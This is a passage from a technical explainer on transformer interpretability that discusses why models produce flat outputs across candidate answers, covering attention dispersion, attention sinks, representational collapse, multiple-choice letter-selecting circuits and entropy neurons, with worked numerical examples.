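| Copies both strongly | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| Copies both weakly | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Copies X more strongly | 10, 8 | 5, 4 | 1 |
| Suppresses both | −10, −10 | −5, −5 | 0 |

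Only the head that copies both candidates strongly can explain why the two dominate the output. The head that copies X more strongly would by itself produce a 73–27 split. Wang and colleagues found two suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the experimenters removed the name movers' information from the input to these heads, both heads attended about equally to the two names, with differences in weight of 0.08 and 0.0006. From the attention map alone, they could be mistaken for heads that copy both names.

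Splitting a head's direct contribution by the position it came from distinguishes these cases. Position j adds to the logit of token t

a_j · ((o_j − mean(o_j)) ⊙ γ) · u_t / σ(x_L), where o_j = x_j W_V W_O

If a head copies X and Y evenly, the position of X should mainly raise X's logit and the position of Y should mainly raise Y's, by similar amounts. Elhage and colleagues use a simpler check, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. When no token matches, heads often put weight on a default token, such as the first one, whose value vector tends to be small. The check corrects for weight on tokens that contribute little, but it doesn't show which logits the head raises.

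A head can raise two candidates equally while attending to only one token. Elhage and colleagues found that if a single head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the value it copies from "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last. One token position can also contain information about several items. In a test of two items with different colours, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found that a probe could read the target's colours from the target's token only slightly better than the other item's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. *Slot Machines* (2026) also found information about several items at single positions, and found that the non-frontier models it studied struggled with a task that seemed to require several bindings at one position.

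Averaging attention maps over prompts can also hide which name a head selects. In Adhikari's two-head model, the second head's average map spreads weight over the first two names, but separate maps for the two name orders show that the head selects the unrepeated name in both.

Finding a head that divides its attention evenly also doesn't explain why its attention scores were equal. The missing signal may be one that an earlier head normally supplies, as in GPT-2's name task, or the relevant computation may involve several heads. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that an approximation of an attention layer worked substantially worse when each of its features could use only one head. The update calls the question of why models attend where they do the main unsolved problem, and notes that on a multiple-choice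 question, the interesting part of the computation is choosing which answer to attend to.

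## Attention that spreads thin over a long context

An attention head can also fail to separate two candidates because it gives very little weight to the token that should decide between them. The weights add up to 1, so every extra token in the context takes some weight from the others. In a long prompt, a head may score the decisive token well above every other token and still give it only a few per cent of the weight. This effect, called attention dispersion, follows from the softmax formula, so one can calculate how severe it can become.

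### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a limit on the weight that any one token can receive. Suppose a head attends to n tokens. Let M be its highest attention score, m its lowest, and d = M − m the spread. In the softmax formula for the weight on token k, the numerator is at most exp(M). Each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m), so their sum is at least n · exp(m). Therefore

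a_k ≤ exp(M) / (n · exp(m)) = exp(d) / n

The same steps in reverse show that every weight is at least exp(−d)/n. If d stays bounded as n grows, every weight falls in proportion to 1/n. These formulas assume a temperature of 1. At a temperature of θ, d/θ replaces d, so lowering the temperature has the same effect as widening the spread.

The lemma requires a limit on d that holds at every context length n. A finite vocabulary provides one, because one of the finitely many token vectors must be the longest. An MLP is a continuous function, so it maps a closed and bounded set of inputs to a bounded set of outputs. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however many there are. After any number of layers, the queries and keys therefore have a maximum length that depends on the model's weights and not on n, so their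 dot products, the attention scores, are also bounded. Every softmax head that attends to the whole context must therefore eventually disperse as n grows.

*SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to any bounded set of inputs and to some other forms of attention, including linear attention and differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another. It also gives an example of how a head with unbounded scores can avoid spreading its attention thin. If the score of the j-th token is −2 log j, the exponentials are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the first token keeps more than 60% of the weight at any length. The gap between the highest and lowest scores in this example grows with the logarithm of the context length n, and several of the proposed remedies make the gap grow in the same way.

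### How long the context has to be

The theorem guarantees that the weights eventually fall below any chosen level, but whether this happens at a thousand tokens or a billion depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread by giving two of Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the heads of Gemma 2B, it averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In Gemma 7B, the average was 5.82 and the range was 0.09 to 32.74.

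A given spread allows the largest weight when one token has the highest score and all the others share the lowest:

a = exp(d) / (exp(d) + n − 1)

If one token scores 5.69 higher than 16 others with equal scores, its weight relative to each of them is e^5.69, or about 296, so it gets 296/(296 + 16), or 95% of the attention. Among 4,000 tokens, the same gap gives it 296/(296 + 3,999), or 7%. A head with Gemma 2B's widest spread, 14.78, could still give one token 99.8% of its attention among 4,000 tokens and 72% among a million. Heads in the same model can therefore differ by a factor of thousands in the context length at which dispersion becomes a problem, so the average spread isn't enough to tell whether the head that matters for a particular answer is affected.

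These are best cases, because the other tokens in a real text won't all have the lowest score. If they all scored 2 above the lowest, the leading token's advantage would shrink to 3.69 and its weight among 4,000 tokens would be 1%. But when the same information appears in several places, each place adds to its total weight. If 20 of the 4,000 tokens carry the same clue and each scores 5.69 above the rest, together they get 60% of the weight.

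The spread of attention scores also depends on training. Veličković and colleagues show that a wide spread requires large query and key matrices, and they suggest that training stops enlarging them once attention is sharp enough. With 16 rivals, raising the lead from 5.69 to 8 increases the weight only from 95% to 99.5%. With 3,999 rivals, the same change would increase it from 7% to 43%. Training a head on short contexts therefore does little to produce the larger lead it would need in long ones.

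### Measurements of dispersion

Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to give the label of the highest-valued item in a set, so that they could observe dispersion in isolation. Each item had a random value between 0 and 1 and a random label from ten classes. The training sets had 5 to 16 items. On sets of 16, the network was right 98.6% of the time and its attention was sharply focused on the correct item. Its accuracy fell to 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. As the sets grew, the attention weights became closer to equal.

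Dispersion is probably only part of the reason accuracy fell. When n values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the largest and the second largest is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The much smaller gap in the larger sets would make it hard for a head to pick out the largest value even if the number of items had no effect.

The same researchers asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a sequence and plotted the entropy of the attention heads in its first block as the sequence grew. They present the plot as evidence that dispersion also occurs in a language model. Entropy is an imperfect measure of dispersion because it can rise while the largest weight stays the same. A head that gives 95% of its attention to one token and divides the rest equally has an entropy of 0.34 nats with 16 other tokens and 0.61 with 3,999. Tracking the weight on the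 token that determines the answer avoids this problem.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made that kind of measurement at much greater lengths. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read 256 documents and a query, then generate a four-digit code identifying the relevant document. On questions from a web-search dataset, the model found the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents, 18.8% among 5,000 and 0.2% among 10,000 (about a million tokens). As the collection grew, irrelevant documents replaced the right one in the average that attention computes. The right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of that output hardly changed.

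At every collection size tested, individual heads gave the right document the highest score before softmax more often than the model generated that document's code. This supports dilution as a cause, since the right document could still score highest in a head when the output no longer identified it. But the heads' ranking also became less reliable as the collection grew, so the match between the query and the right document weakened as well.

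### From thin attention to equal candidates

Suppose a prompt contains one token that determines whether the answer is X or Y. An attention head that put all its weight on this token would raise the log-odds of X against Y by 10, and one that gave it a weight of a would raise them by 10a. The table assumes that this token's attention score, before the softmax, is 5.69 higher than those of the other tokens, which are all equal, and that nothing else in the prompt favours X or Y.

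| Tokens attended to | Weight on the decisive token | Log-odds of X against Y | Probabilities of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.949 | 9.5 | 99.99%, 0.01% |
| 300 | 0.497 | 5.0 | 99.3%, 0.7% |
| 4,000 | 0.069 | 0.69 | 67%, 33% |
| 30,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 52%, 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 51%, 49% |

The output stays confident long after the attention weight starts to fall, because log-odds of 5 are already close to certainty. It flattens as the log-odds drop below 1. The candidate mass can remain high throughout if other heads or MLPs have narrowed the answer to X or Y.

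*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves a general form of this result. In a transformer with softmax attention and fixed weights, exchanging one input symbol other than the last changes the final activation by at most a constant times 1/n. In the first layer, the exchanged symbol gets an attention weight of at most exp(d)/n from every other position, so the activations there change by an amount of order 1/n. The next layer averages these small changes with the large change at the exchanged symbol's position, which again has a weight of order 1/n. More layers increase the constant, but the change is still of order 1/n. The last symbol is an exception because its vector reaches the output directly through the residual stream.

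One of Hahn's examples is a text of round and square brackets in which every opening bracket must be closed by one of the same type. Changing one "(" to "[" far back in the text can change the correct closing bracket from ")" to "]". The model's predictions for the two texts become almost identical as the text gets longer, so it can't give a high probability to the right bracket in both. Its average loss on the choice between ")" and "]" approaches log 2 or more, where log 2 is the loss from giving each bracket equal probability. A model that tracked the brackets perfectly would have a loss of zero on this choice.

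A flat output can still rank the candidates correctly. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer by hand to decide whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one. One head attends to the first symbol with a score lead of c, and the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are

l = ± ½ · exp(c) / (exp(c) + n − 1)

The sign is positive if the string begins with a one. With c at 5.69, the probability of the right answer is 62% when n is 17 and 51% when n is 4,000. Because the sign is always correct, accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the transformer made no errors, even as its loss approached that of a coin flip.

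Chiang and Cholak also show that layer normalisation can restore the lost confidence. If the residual stream contains only l, −l and zeros, dividing by the standard deviation rescales l to the same size however small it was. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which prevents a full recovery as l approaches zero. Real residual streams also contain much more than the difference between two candidates, so the divisor doesn't shrink along with that difference.

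Dispersion can also lead to a wrong answer instead of a flat one, because the other tokens usually contribute something. Chiang and Cholak describe a second version of their transformer in which every symbol adds a small vote for its own value:

l = ± ½ · (exp(c) − 1) / (exp(c) + n − 1) + (k − n/2) / (exp(c) + n − 1)

Here k is the number of ones in the string. When c is 5.69 and n is 4,000, the first term is −0.034 for a string that begins with a zero. If the string contains 2,400 ones, the second term adds 0.093, which makes the total positive and the answer wrong. The output is flat only when the contributions of the irrelevant tokens roughly cancel. When they don't cancel and later layers amplify the difference, the model can assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

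To check whether dilution explains a fall in the decisive token's weight, an analyst can rearrange the softmax formula:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s − log Σ exp(s_j), summed over the other tokens

The left side is the log-odds of the weight, and s is the decisive token's own score. When the weight falls from 95% to 7% in the Gemma example, the left side falls by 5.52. The number of rivals grew from 16 to 3,999, and the logarithm of that ratio is also 5.52, so the extra tokens account for the whole fall. If s had dropped as well, the head would be matching the token less strongly, and the explanation would have to include whatever supplies the head's queries and keys. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that filler text weakened the lexical signal, which suggests that added rivals and a lower s can occur together in the same long prompt.

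### Remedies

Chiang and Cholak proposed multiplying every attention score by log n. A token that leads equal rivals by c before the change then gets

a = n^c / (n^c + n − 1)

If c is 1, the weight stays at about one half at any length. If c is above 1, the weight approaches 1 as the context grows, and if c is below 1, it still falls to zero. The lemma no longer applies because the spread now increases with n. The method therefore keeps weight on the decisive token only if the head already scores it far enough above the others.

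In the experiments, ordinary transformers trained on strings of about 10 symbols were hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Transformers with scaled attention scores were perfectly accurate at every training length tested. The effect on real text was smaller. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, with models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, scaling raised BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, as expected if the problem comes from contexts longer than those in training.

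Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, turned this into a replacement for softmax that multiplies the scores by s · log n, where s is learned. Nakanishi reports faster pretraining and better retrieval of key information in long contexts. Switching to it during or after pretraining gave some of the benefit, but less than using it from the start. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) provides a partly independent check, reporting that Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval of a passkey from a long text with almost all of the position-encoding methods tested.

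Veličković and colleagues proposed adaptive temperature, which measures how spread out a head's attention is by computing the entropy of its weights, then lowers the temperature according to a fitted curve. Without retraining, it raised the maximum-finding network's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. These gains were statistically significant but recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. In Gemma 2B, using the method only when running the model didn't work well, because the test problems contained numbers that span several tokens and forcing attention onto a single token was inappropriate. When the researchers also used it during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. They call the method ad hoc because it doesn't remove the limit they proved.

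Setting the temperature to zero would put all the attention weight on the highest-scoring token. This would prevent dispersion but reduce accuracy, because on large sets the highest-scoring token is often the wrong one. Every method that sharpens attention has a milder form of this risk.

Other methods limit how many tokens can receive weight. If a head keeps only its 16 highest scores, the decisive token competes with 15 others at any context length, and a lead of 5.69 gives it 95% of the weight. If the decisive token isn't among the 16, it gets no weight. Attention within a fixed window also avoids dispersion, as Tran and colleagues point out, but it can't reach information outside the window. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, and adds a learned scaling that depends on the context. The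 paper reports consistent improvements over Scalable-Softmax across a range of tasks. In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) found that keeping only the highest scores can speed up training, but they studied inputs like those in the training data, so their results don't show whether it helps on longer inputs.

The largest measured improvement comes from Gollapudi and colleagues, who combined scaling by the logarithm of the collection's size with attention to only some of the documents. Accuracy at about a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional search method, which compares one vector for the query with one for each document, scored 20.2% using the same base model. Since that method doesn't spread attention over the collection, much of the remaining error may come from the difficulty of the task, as the collection contained many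 documents chosen to resemble the right ones.

### Heads parked on the first token

Many heads put most of their weight on a single token that seems irrelevant, often the first one in the prompt. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Like a dispersed head, a head with a sink gives little weight to the decisive token, but its attention is concentrated. If the first of 4,000 tokens has a pre-softmax score 12 higher than the others, which all score the same, it gets 97.6% of the weight and the head's entropy is low.

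Sinks seem to result partly from softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proposes another cause, based on a simplified model of a head in which training adjusts the value vectors and the attention scores together. Small initial differences between the tokens grew during training until one token had almost all the weight, even though evenly spread weights would have fitted the data equally well. In transformers trained on a copying task, a sink appeared with softmax attention but not with two alternatives whose weights don't have to add up to 1.

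Because the value vectors of these default tokens tend to be small, a parked head neither raises the candidates' scores nor separates them. An analyst can compare the head's attention map with its map on a short prompt that the model answers confidently. If the head is parked on the short prompt too, it probably doesn't contribute to the answer. If it attends to the decisive token on the short prompt but to the sink on the long one, either the head no longer picks out that token or the token's lead is too small to compete with the sink. In the example with 4,000 tokens, a decisive token with a lead of 5.69 would get 0.2% of the weight with the sink and 7% without it.

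### Different inputs with the same final representation

In a long context, two different prompts can also produce almost the same vector at the last position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) call this representational collapse in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They proved that if one sequence is a copy of another with its last token repeated, the final representations of the two become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades with distance. Attention at the last token then computes almost the same average in both cases, because one more copy of a token barely changes an average over thousands.

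The researchers compared Gemma 7B's representations of a string of ones and the same string with an extra one. At a length of around 50, the representations differed by close to the smallest amount that the number format could record. With strings of varied digits, the difference also shrank, but more slowly. Limited precision makes the problem worse. In bfloat16, a common format for running language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If the decisive token has a weight of 0.003, as at 100,000 tokens in the table above, it might change an entry of the stream from 1 to 1.003, which the format rounds back to 1.

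Collapse makes the outputs for different prompts the same, but the candidates within that output can still have unequal probabilities. Gemini 1.5 gave definite wrong answers when Barbero and colleagues tested it on long strings. Asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. Asked to count the ones in a string, it most often answered 100, whatever the correct number. In the test that varies the evidence in the prompt, collapse makes the slope b close to zero, but the intercept a can have any value, so the output is flat only if a is also close to zero.

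The position of the decisive token also matters. Gemini copied the first digit of such a string more reliably than the last. Barbero and colleagues explain this by counting the routes information can take to the final position. With two attention layers and five tokens, information from the first token has five routes, one through each position, while information from the last token has only one, through its own position. They call the resulting loss of sensitivity to particular tokens over-squashing. Early tokens only tend to have the advantage, because the attention weights along each route also matter and models often learn to favour recent text.

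Changing the prompt can sometimes prevent collapse. In a test of copying a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's representations well apart. Telling Gemini that the last digit was not necessarily a one also helped considerably. An analyst can check for collapse by running two prompts that differ only in the decisive token and comparing their residual streams at the last position. If the streams are nearly identical at full numerical precision, the model has lost the evidence before the output. If they differ clearly but the candidates remain tied in both prompts, the evidence reached the last position, and the cause is how the model converts it into logits.

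## Later layers that raise all the candidates without choosing one

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to move probability onto the admissible answers, such as the letters A to D, and favour one of them. The candidate mass measures how much probability these answers hold together, and the candidate shares measure how it is divided among them. If a model moves probability onto the letters without favouring one, they hold nearly all the probability in nearly equal parts.

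### Candidate mass and choice

One can write each candidate's logit as the average over the candidates plus a deviation:

l_i = c + d_i, where the deviations d_i add up to 0

The shares depend only on the deviations, because c cancels when softmax runs over the candidates alone. The odds of the whole candidate set against the rest of the vocabulary are

M / (1 − M) = exp(c) · Σ exp(d_i) / Σ exp(l_v), where the last sum runs over all other tokens

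A component that raises all the candidates equally, such as an attention head that copies them evenly, increases c and therefore the mass, but leaves the shares unchanged.

The table shows invented readings from two 32-layer models whose average candidate logits rise identically. At every layer of both models, the exponentials of the non-candidate tokens' logits add up to e¹⁰, and B, C and D have equal shares.

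| Layer (invented numbers) | Average candidate logit | Mass and A's share, model that chooses A | Mass and A's share, model that does not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.001, 0.26 | 0.001, 0.26 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.07, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.26 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.86, 0.71 | 0.80, 0.26 |
| 32 | 13 | 0.999, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.26 |

Both models end with at least 99% of the probability on the four letters. The normalised entropy of the letters' shares is 0.09 in the model that chooses one letter and 1.00 in the model that does not.

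The training loss splits in the same way. If A is correct,

−log p_A = −log M − log q_A

At layer 8, the mass accounts for 6.6 nats of the loss and the share for 1.3. Raising the mass alone removes almost all of the 6.6 nats, while an even split between four options adds no more than 1.39. This may be one reason why models often give a wrong answer of the right kind. The two terms also respond to different changes in the prompt. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the answer options and two worked examples, for at least 95% of questions the probability outside the options was too small to change which option ranked first, so almost all remaining errors came from choosing the wrong option.

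Raising the candidate answers and choosing among them also tend to happen at different depths. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a tuned lens to track the average rank of the answer options at each layer of four models. The options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers, and their order changed later. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia 6.9B kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. When the task was to label a text "positive" or "negative", "positive" led on average until the last layer.

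To check this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues copied the residual stream at the answer position from a sentiment question into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. This shows where the model has settled on a set of options, but not where it picks one, since the late copy would have the same effect whether the two labels were tied or already decided. Ranks don't measure flatness either, because the letters fill the top four places whether their probabilities are 0.25 each or 0.97 for one and 0.01 for each of the others.

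### How models select an answer letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* traces both jobs in three models that handle multiple-choice questions well: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The questions came from MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage) and a synthetic set called Colors. Each Colors question states its own answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and then lists four colours labelled with letters. Without the letters, all the models gave the right colour word every time, so a wrong letter means the model failed to connect the answer with its label.

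The patching experiment used two versions of each question, one with the correct answer under A and one with it under B. The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly in both versions. While the model processed the first version, they replaced one layer's residual stream at the last position with the stream from the second version. If the answer changes from A to B, the stream at that layer already contains what determines the letter.

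In Olmo, which has 32 layers, replacements on Colors changed the answer from A to B only at layer 24 or later. Layer 24 was also the most important on HellaSwag, where layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. Patching smaller parts of the model traced the effect at layer 24 to a single attention head. The logit lens showed the largest increases in the chosen letter's score at layers 26 and 29. Perhaps it takes a few layers to turn the selected answer into a higher score for its letter.

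Attention and MLP outputs both raised the letters' logits strongly at layer 29, but the MLPs raised all four by similar amounts. The gap between the right letter and the others came from attention at layers 26, 27 and 29. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably affected any letter, and these heads generally also separated the letters. If they received no useful signal, the MLPs could still lift all four letters above the rest of the vocabulary without separating them, which would make the output flat across the letters. This is an inference, because the measurements covered only questions that the model answered correctly.

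The format of the prompt affects when the letters appear. With labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right set at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. Someone who read the shares of Q, Z, R and X at layer 27 of Olmo might find them flat and conclude too early that the model had no preference. Without worked examples in the prompt, Olmo's accuracy was similar, but the valid letters dropped temporarily at layer 28 and the chosen letter didn't get far ahead of the other tokens in the last layers.

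### What weak models do

The Colors questions also show when a model learns the format. The base version of Olmo 7B went from near-chance accuracy to almost 100% on them between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though some of the checkpoints that succeeded still did poorly on the harder benchmarks. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model usually ranked the right letter first, but by a small margin. By about 652,000 steps, the chosen letter had most of the probability.

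Accuracy doesn't measure this growth. If the other three letters tie, a logit lead of 0.2 gives the right letter 29% of the four letters' combined probability and a lead of 5 gives it 98%, but both count as correct. When the letters are almost tied, a slight built-in bias toward one letter can decide the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* suggests that such small margins may also explain how Li and Gao (2024) greatly reduced GPT-2's tendency to answer A by changing a single vector in an MLP.

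A model that has learned the format can still have small margins on questions that are hard for other reasons. The final Olmo base checkpoint did well on Colors, but its margins stayed small on the datasets where it performed worse, even when it answered correctly. The correct letter's score also varied more on those datasets, and layers 30 and 31 suppressed it.

The same comparison can help explain a flat output in any model. An analyst can add the answer to the prompt without changing the question or labels. If the letters' probabilities remain equal, the model probably can't connect answers with labels in this format. If they diverge, the format works, and the model lacked either the relevant knowledge or a way to use it.

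### Letter-selecting heads in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads. The paper compared the model with two smaller ones from the same family on MMLU, scoring each by either its preferred letter or its preferred answer text.

| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
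|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did somewhat better than chance on the text but no better than chance on the letters. On a synthetic task that required no factual knowledge, only the 70B model did better than chance. The 7B model therefore seems to have had some of the relevant knowledge but been unable to express it as a letter.

Lieberum and colleagues looked for the components that choose between the letters by measuring how much each head and MLP added to the correct letter's logit, minus the average it added to all four letters' logits. In the notation above, this measures a contribution to d_i and ignores c. They note that this method misses components that identify A to D as the relevant tokens, and that finding those would require a comparison with the average over the whole vocabulary.

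On six MMLU topics where the model did well, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to choosing the correct letter. Copying the activity of all 45 from a run where a different letter was correct recovered most of the model's performance on that letter. Some of the heads attended mainly to the correct letter in the option list and raised its logit. Others attended to all four letters about equally, to one fixed letter, or to the last few tokens. The heads with even attention were among the 32 because they still favoured the correct letter on average.

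Chinchilla's MLPs behaved differently from Olmo's. Most of the 13 MLPs strongly raised one or two particular letters when those letters were correct. When another letter was correct, they contributed little or even did harm. The two studies measured different things, and the Chinchilla list contains only MLPs that help to choose, but it is still unsafe to assume that attention always makes the choice and MLPs always raise every option.

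The heads that attend to the correct letter depend on earlier heads, which attend to the text of the correct answer and pass information about it to the last position. The later heads form their queries from this information and their keys from the four labels. After subtracting averages, Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary A-to-D questions. In those three dimensions, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query pointed roughly towards the key for the correct letter.

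This geometry shows how a weak signal leads to a tie. Suppose the four keys k_A to k_D form a perfect tetrahedron centred on zero, and the query is λ k_A. Leaving out the usual scaling by head width, the attention scores are λ|k|² for A and −λ|k|²/3 for each of the others, so A leads by

(4/3) λ |k|²

If |k|² is 3 (an invented value) and λ is 1, the lead is 4, and A gets 95% of the attention that goes to the labels. If λ is 0.1, the lead is 0.4, and A gets 33%. If λ is 0, each of the four labels gets 25%. The real queries formed less distinct groups than the keys did, and Lieberum and colleagues speculate that this spread reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

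They tested whether the three dimensions represent a general signal for "Nth item in a list", which should work with any labels, and got mixed results. With random letters in place of A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of the signal seems specific to the usual letters. With numbers, the model did poorly at the task and these heads didn't seem to help. The keys and queries for unfamiliar labels pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D but were shorter. In the invented example, halving the length of both reduces A's lead from 4 to 1 and its attention from 95% to 48%. Changing the labels can therefore flatten the attention even if the model has identified the right option.

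### Choosing an option before its letter

Most of these measurements come from the last token position, but a model may select an option at an earlier token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models answered school science questions. The probes could predict the model's choice from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only from later layers at the words that introduce the answer.

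They then shuffled the letters while keeping the option texts in place, and used the same probes without retraining. At the line break, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the probes could identify the letter but no longer the place. A model could therefore select the second option and still give the four letters equal probability if it failed to connect that option with its letter.

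Patching gives a reason for some caution about the probe results, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Changing the part of the stream that identified the winner had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the final opening bracket, just before the letter. A separate signal at the end of each option, marking whether that option is correct, also influenced the answer. Wong and colleagues swapped this signal between the correct option and a wrong one. In Llama, the logit of the wrong option's letter moved 75 to 87% of the way to the value it has when that letter is the right answer. In Qwen, it moved 38 to 45% of the way. Both models are fairly small, and the study used one prompt format, so the exact positions may differ in other models or formats.

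### Questions with several right answers

Raising several candidates is the correct first step when a question has more than one answer. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, both models raised all three answers and then lowered those they had already given, rather than recalling a different answer each time.

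In the middle layers, attention first carried information about the subject, such as the country's name, to the last position. From those layers onwards, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including those already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits. When Yan and Jia blocked that attention, the MLPs lowered the earlier answers less, which indicates that the MLPs normally strengthen the suppression. The MLPs also raised the new answers less, so the answers already in the list help the model recall more answers.

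Suppressing an answer the model has already given narrows the set of candidates but doesn't have to choose among the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou each have a logit of 12 and the model has just listed Beijing. Lowering Beijing's logit by 6 leaves it with a probability of about 0.1% and the other two with almost exactly 50% each. This tie is reasonable because either city is a correct next answer. A three-way tie at the same point would suggest that the suppression had failed. In the final layers of the real models, attention from the last position to itself gave the highest logit of the three to the answer that came next, so something did separate the remaining answers.

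Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct, which the models produced for about 70% of countries but only 10 to 15% of artists and actors. Their results therefore don't show whether other lists fail because the model doesn't suppress answers it has already given or because it doesn't know enough correct ones. They also read the components with the logit lens and used one prompt template for each model and dataset.

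### When late sharpening does not appear

Removing answers that no longer fit resembles the last of four stages that Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. In their account, the first layers combine nearby tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of the text. Around the middle of the model, many components start to turn these features into plausible next tokens. The final layers then sharpen the distribution by lowering the probabilities of tokens that don't fit.

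Part of the evidence comes from two types of MLP neuron in models from five families. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons become common from the middle layers and peak at about 85% of the model's depth, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. In another experiment, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice. When the block came from the second half of the model, repeating it lowered the entropy of the output, as one would expect if those layers sharpen the output distribution.

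Such sharpening can remove every other token without choosing between the candidates. Enlarging the existing differences between candidates also doesn't create a preference where there was none. Tripling log-odds of 2 between two candidates raises the leader's share from 88% to 99.8%, but tripling log-odds of 0.1 raises it only from 52% to 57%. The same late computation can therefore produce a confident output on one prompt and a flat one on another.

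When the shares fail to sharpen, the log-odds before the last few layers help show why. If they are near zero there but clearly positive on similar prompts that the model answers well, the late layers had little difference to enlarge, and the cause probably lies earlier. If the log-odds were far from zero and then moved toward it, a late component probably reduced the difference. If the candidate mass stays low through the final layers, the prompt format or the choice of candidate tokens is a more likely cause than missing knowledge about the answer.

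The four stages are averages over a large amount of text. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that individual tokens may follow other paths. The layer at which a preference should have appeared also depends on the prompt, as Olmo's later switch to unusual letters shows.

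## Final-layer components that lower confidence

The last few layers of a transformer usually sharpen its output, but they also contain components that make it less confident. If the log-odds between two candidates are clearly above zero in the middle layers and then fall, one of these components may be responsible. The best studied are entropy neurons, a few neurons in the last MLP that change how spread out the output probabilities are while mostly keeping the tokens' ranking.

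### How an entropy neuron works

When an entropy neuron activates, it adds a long vector to the residual stream. The vector points in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so it has little direct effect on any token's logit. But it makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger standard deviation σ and every logit difference shrinks.

Let w be the neuron's output vector, with its mean subtracted, and n its activation. The stream changes from x to x + n w, and the logit difference between candidates X and Y becomes

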